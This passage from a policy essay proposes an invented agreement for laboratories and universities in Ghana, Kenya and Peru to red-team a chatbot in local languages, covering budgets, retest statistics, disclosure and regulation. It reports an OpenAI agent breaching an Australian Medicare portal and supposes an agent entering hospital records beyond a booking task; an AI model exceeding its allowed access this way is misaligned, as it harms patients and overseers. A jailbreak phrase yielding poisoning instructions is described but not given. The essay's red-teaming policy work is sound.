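This is easier than supplying a drug because a repaired model costs the laboratory almost nothing extra for each user, so there is no equivalent of the gap between $40 and $400. But a drug stays the same after approval, while laboratories replace their models every few months, and a new version can bring an old fault back. The duty should therefore last beyond the first repair. Rerunning the confirmed prompts on each new version for two years would be a reasonable minimum.

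There is little evidence that laboratories repair a weakness and then have the partners who found it test again. The published accounts of Singapore's challenges, Google's African projects and the government institutes' joint tests describe no such case. The nearest published case is from Microsoft. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider et al., 2024) describes a "break-fix" cycle in which a red team attacked small language models, the developers trained the models on examples aimed at the faults, and the team attacked again. The models improved on safety benchmarks over several rounds, and the team also tested later multilingual versions. But the red team belonged to Microsoft, and the benchmark scores do not track a single weakness in a single language from discovery to retest. Other laboratories may make such repairs without publishing them.

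The partners also need to agree on what counts as repaired. Suppose the chatbot wrote the letter in 34 of 50 attempts before the repair and in none of 50 afterwards. When no attempts fail, a common rule of thumb estimates the highest plausible failure rate, with 95% confidence, as three divided by the number of attempts. Here that is 3 ÷ 50, or 6%, which could still mean many letters if thousands of people ask. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 300 attempts without a failure. A computer can run those in minutes, but people who know Dagbani have to write the different versions of the prompt, since repeating one wording 300 times would prove little.

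### An invented agreement

The following agreement is invented, including its sums and dates. A laboratory wants to test a new chatbot in Dagbani, Dholuo and Quechua before releasing it on 14 June. Its partners are universities in Tamale in Ghana, Kisumu in Kenya and Cusco in Peru. Each university recruits 20 testers, who work 20 hours a week for four weeks. Most of the terms adapt practice from clinical trials, and nobody has tried them together.

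| Date | Step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Share the full budget and list everyone who can refuse permission | The laboratory and the three universities |
| 1 February | Choose the harms | All four for the shared part; each university for its own part |
| 15 February | Fix the scoring guide, the severe harms and the standard for a repair | All four; an outside adjudicator settles disputes |
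| 26 March | Finish ethics review | Each university's ethics committee |
| 5–30 April | Test | Each university runs its own site |
| 14 May | Confirm the list of weaknesses | Annotators; the adjudicator in disputed cases |
| 4 June | Deliver the repairs, or written reasons for not making them | The laboratory |
| 7–11 June | Retest in all three languages | The universities |
| 14 June | Release the chatbot | The laboratory, within the limits it accepted in February |
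| 12 September | Publish a summary of each weakness | Any of the universities |

The September date is 90 days after release, as in the disclosure rule proposed for the Dagbani project.

The laboratory pays $150,000, not counting its own engineers' time on the repairs.

| Item | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wages for testers and annotators | $40,300 | 27% |
| University staff and overheads, $15,000 each | $45,000 | 30% |
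| Retest, $6,000 for each university | $18,000 | 12% |
| Counselling, insurance and legal help | $15,400 | 10% |
| Adjudicator and data audit | $12,000 | 8% |
| Focus groups with local people | $6,000 | 4% |
| Paid time to write and review publications | $2,500 | 2% |
| Reserve for unexpected costs | $10,800 | 7% |

The 60 testers work 4,800 hours in all, at an average of $7 an hour across the three cities. They produce about 9,600 answers, and two annotators spend three minutes on each. Wages are little more than a quarter of the total, so a laboratory that budgets only for them will run short. Before testing begins, the retest money goes into an account held by a third party.

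All three universities see the whole budget. Schroeder and colleagues report that heads of Kenyan ethics committees had dealt with foreign investigators who refused to give a full breakdown of their costs. Without that breakdown, a committee can't tell whether the budget includes any money for counselling.

Any tester can stop her own work. A university or its ethics committee can halt testing at its own site immediately and explain afterwards, and two universities together can halt the whole project. The laboratory can also end the project, but must still pay the testers for the full four weeks. The adjudicator cannot stop the work, because someone who settles disputes over results should not also run the test.

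### Where the clauses conflict

**Local choice and comparable results.** Each university wants to test the harms that matter locally, while the laboratory also wants to know whether the chatbot is less safe in Quechua than in Dagbani. The comparison needs only a modest number of shared cases, which leaves each university room to test local harms. If the chatbot fails on 10% of the shared cases in one language and 20% in another, about 200 cases in each language would give the partners an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing three pairs of languages raises the risk of a false alarm, and correcting for that requires about 260 cases in each language.

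If each of the 20 testers at a site spends an hour on each of 13 shared cases, the comparison takes 13 of her 80 hours, and the university can decide how she spends the rest. To detect a smaller gap, such as 10% versus 15%, the partners would need about 900 shared cases in each language, which would take more than half of all the testers' time.

A university may change the setting and wording of a shared case, but not the harm or how openly the prompt asks for it. If the team in Cusco finds that a case makes no sense in Quechua, it drops the case, and the partners exclude that case from the comparison for every language. The same rule applies to changes an ethics committee requires. If the committee in Kisumu forbids prompts about sexual violence, the partners compare the languages on the remaining cases.

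**Warning people and helping attackers.** Suppose a tester in Kisumu finds on 20 April that a phrase in Dholuo makes the chatbot explain how to poison someone, and that translations of it work in the other two languages. Her university wants to warn a local hospital. The team in Cusco objects that a warning in Kenya could alert attackers in Peru.

Under the agreement, the phrase stays secret until the repair works in all three languages, so the most cautious partner prevails. Each university decides on warnings in its own country, but it must first give the other universities and the laboratory 48 hours to object. If any of them objects, the adjudicator has three working days to rule. The laboratory can delay the summary past the publication deadline only if the adjudicator agrees that the summary would help an attacker even without the phrase.

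**Ethics review and the release date.** The ethics committees have almost six weeks. The one in Kisumu might need longer, and the laboratory would be tempted to press it to hurry. Schroeder and colleagues also report that foreign researchers demanded quick approval from Kenyan committees and complained when they did not get it. Under the agreement, a late approval delays only the start of testing at that site. The laboratory may keep its release date, but it must then state publicly that nobody has tested the chatbot in Dholuo. It cannot simply disable Dholuo, because people will type in it anyway.

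The case is harder if the repair fails and, on 11 June, three days before the release, the chatbot still writes the letter to the chief in nine of 50 attempts. The laboratory can postpone the release or stop the chatbot from writing accusations in Dagbani. For an ordinary weakness, it can also release the chatbot with a published statement, signed by a senior manager, that the fault remains. In February it gave up that option for harms that the partners classed as severe. The letter would probably be among them, since accusations of witchcraft have led to killings in Ghana.

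Blocking accusations might also stop a woman from reporting a violent neighbour to the police. The retest therefore includes honest complaints, and a repair fails if it blocks many of them too. If only three days remain before the release, postponing it may be the only safe choice. Laboratories that want to avoid a delay should start testing earlier.

### Who makes sponsors keep their promises

An agreement between a rich company and three universities works only as well as it is enforced. In clinical trials, several outsiders can withhold something the sponsor wants. Funders can withhold money, journals can reject an article, host states can deny permission, and regulators can keep the product off the market.

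Funders have less influence over AI laboratories, which mostly pay for their own tests, than over AI systems in public services. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no major funder of important AI systems in Africa, Latin America or South and Southeast Asia that requires independent evaluation as a condition of funding, and they urge funders to start. The Inter-American Development Bank did commission an audit of a Brazilian hospital system, and the audit became public. Conferences can also set conditions for researchers, as NeurIPS does on pay.

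Host states can exercise control through their courts as well as through permits. In Buenos Aires, two civil society groups challenged the city's use of facial recognition to find fugitives. Court-ordered experts found searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, which made the system unlawful. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who describe this case, also report that Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana and could not get access. Courts can compel this kind of access, which charities can only request. But courts usually act after the harm has occurred, and an American laboratory with no office in the country would be much harder for them to reach than the local authority sued in Buenos Aires.

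### Territorial extension

Regulators can overcome the problem of distance through what the legal scholar Joanne Scott calls territorial extension. A law works this way if something within the territory triggers it, such as an application to sell a medicine, and the authorities must then judge conduct abroad to decide whether the applicant has complied.

The EU has no authority over a hospital in Ghana, for example. But when the Belgian company applies to sell its rotavirus vaccine in Europe, a 2004 regulation requires a statement that any trial outside the EU met the EU's ethical requirements. If the trial did not, the company may lose the European market. It could ignore the requirement if it never wanted to sell in Europe.

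The rule can apply to many trials. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues cite European Medicines Agency figures on medicines submitted for approval between 2005 and 2011. Of the trials behind those applications, 27.8% took place outside both Europe and North America. The pivotal trials, which mattered most for approval, included 23,165 patients at 1,024 sites in Africa. They think it reasonable to assume that the rule gave these patients an extra layer of protection, but acknowledge that there is little data on its effects. Testing this assumption would require comparing those sites with African sites whose sponsors never applied in Europe. The sites were also small, averaging about 23 patients each, which makes it expensive to inspect more than a few.

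Critics mainly object that territorial extension imposes one region's rules on others. They say that the EU often has only a weak link to the conduct it judges, that it intrudes on other states' sovereignty, and that countries should agree on such rules together. Supporters reply that Europe is taking responsibility for harm that its companies and consumers cause abroad. The EU's highest court has accepted the approach for aircraft emissions and animal welfare.

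The supporters' reply is convincing for basic protections, such as consent, that the host country also recognises. It is less convincing if European officials are choosing between two reasonable local practices. The current version of the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to consider the norms of both the country where a study originated and the country where it takes place, so neither set automatically prevails.

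Regulators can also cooperate while still making their own decisions. The European Medicines Agency reviewed lenacapavir for use outside the EU, together with WHO and experts from other countries' regulators, but left each country to decide whether to register it. *Global regulatory collaboration for the assessment of lenacapavir* reports that South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe then registered the drug in record time on the basis of that review. The review covered safety and effectiveness, though, and judgements about ethics may be harder to share.

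Van Kolfschooten and colleagues want the EU to apply territorial extension to AI by approving systems only if developers collected the data ethically, wherever they collected it. The EU could go further and require a laboratory to show that its testers abroad had worked under decent conditions. Only analogy supports this further requirement, and it could backfire, because a laboratory could avoid it by not using any overseas testers. The EU would therefore also have to require testing in the languages that a product's users speak.

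### What binds laboratories in December 2026

The EU's AI Act is the strongest of the current rules. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially and report serious incidents, and from August 2026 the European Commission can fine developers that don't comply. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that developers can sign to show how they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused.

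Developers who sign the code generally have to bring in qualified independent evaluators. They may not retaliate against evaluators who publish responsibly, and they normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. The invented agreement allows 90 days, but if a university's finding falls under the code, the shorter limit should apply.

Most of what the Dagbani testers find would fall outside the code, which concentrates on four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. The Act's definition of systemic risk also centres on effects in the EU. A cruel letter in a Ghanaian village meets neither description. The code also does not cover testers' pay, injuries or credit.

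On 29 September 2026, American companies made a newer set of promises by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes as voluntary. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. None of these commitments is owed to a tester or a partner abroad, but an auditor could still ask how a laboratory treats them if the standards make that part of the audit.

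| Rules | Force | Do they cover testers or partners abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Act is binding; signing the code is optional | They protect some outside evaluators who publish, but not pay, care or credit |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | No specific duty to either |
| Labour and data protection laws in host countries | Binding, if a court can reach the company | Yes for employees' pay and safety and for personal data; contractors have fewer rights |

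On paper, host countries' laws give testers the strongest protection. Ghana, Kenya and Peru all have minimum wages and data protection laws, though none were designed for red teaming. The Kenyan moderators' cases show that a court may treat a foreign technology company as an employer, but that this can take many years. South Korea has made foreign companies easier to reach through its AI law, in force since January 2026, which requires large foreign developers to name a representative in the country.

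For now, most enforcement has to come from the agreement itself. In the invented case, the laboratory deposits $30,000 on top of the budget. It gets the money back when the universities confirm that it has delivered the repairs, or its reasons for not making them, and allowed the retest. If it misses either deadline by more than 30 days, the universities keep the deposit and may publish their summaries at once. Larger disputes go to arbitration. All four countries belong to the 1958 New York Convention, under which courts in one member state enforce arbitrators' awards from another. The university in Tamale could therefore collect an award in California. The laboratory pays the arbitrator's fees, and the result is public. Testers are not parties to the agreement, so one clause lets them enforce the terms on pay and care themselves.

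### A deadline for telling the host

The agreement also needs a deadline for reporting accidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Earlier notice might not have prevented any harm in this case, but it would have let the government check months sooner whether anyone's records were at risk and look for similar breaches elsewhere.

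Existing deadlines would not necessarily have helped. The EU code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but the report goes to the EU's AI Office, which has no duty to Australia. A partner abroad could be in the same position as Australia. Suppose a tester in Kisumu asks an AI agent to book a clinic appointment, and the agent gets into the hospital's patient records instead. The laboratory's engineers in California might see this in their logs weeks before anyone in Kenya knows.

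Under the agreement, whoever first has good reason to suspect such an accident must tell the affected organisation and the host university within 72 hours. In this first notice, they report what happened and which systems the agent reached, even if nobody yet knows why it happened. The university then informs the government, unless that would endanger testers. The GDPR sets the same 72-hour limit for reporting a data breach to the authorities. In clinical trials, EU law gives sponsors seven days to report an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening, and 15 days to report other serious unexpected reactions.

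The agreement lets a laboratory withdraw a mistaken notice and says that giving one admits no fault, since laboratories may object that early notices will include false alarms and that lawyers will treat them as confessions. Because the deadline for giving notice runs from the first suspicion, a laboratory could delay it by not looking. Its staff must therefore check every day during the four weeks of testing what the agents did outside the test environment. If they saw the clinic's records in the log on a Monday, the hospital in Kisumu would know by Thursday.
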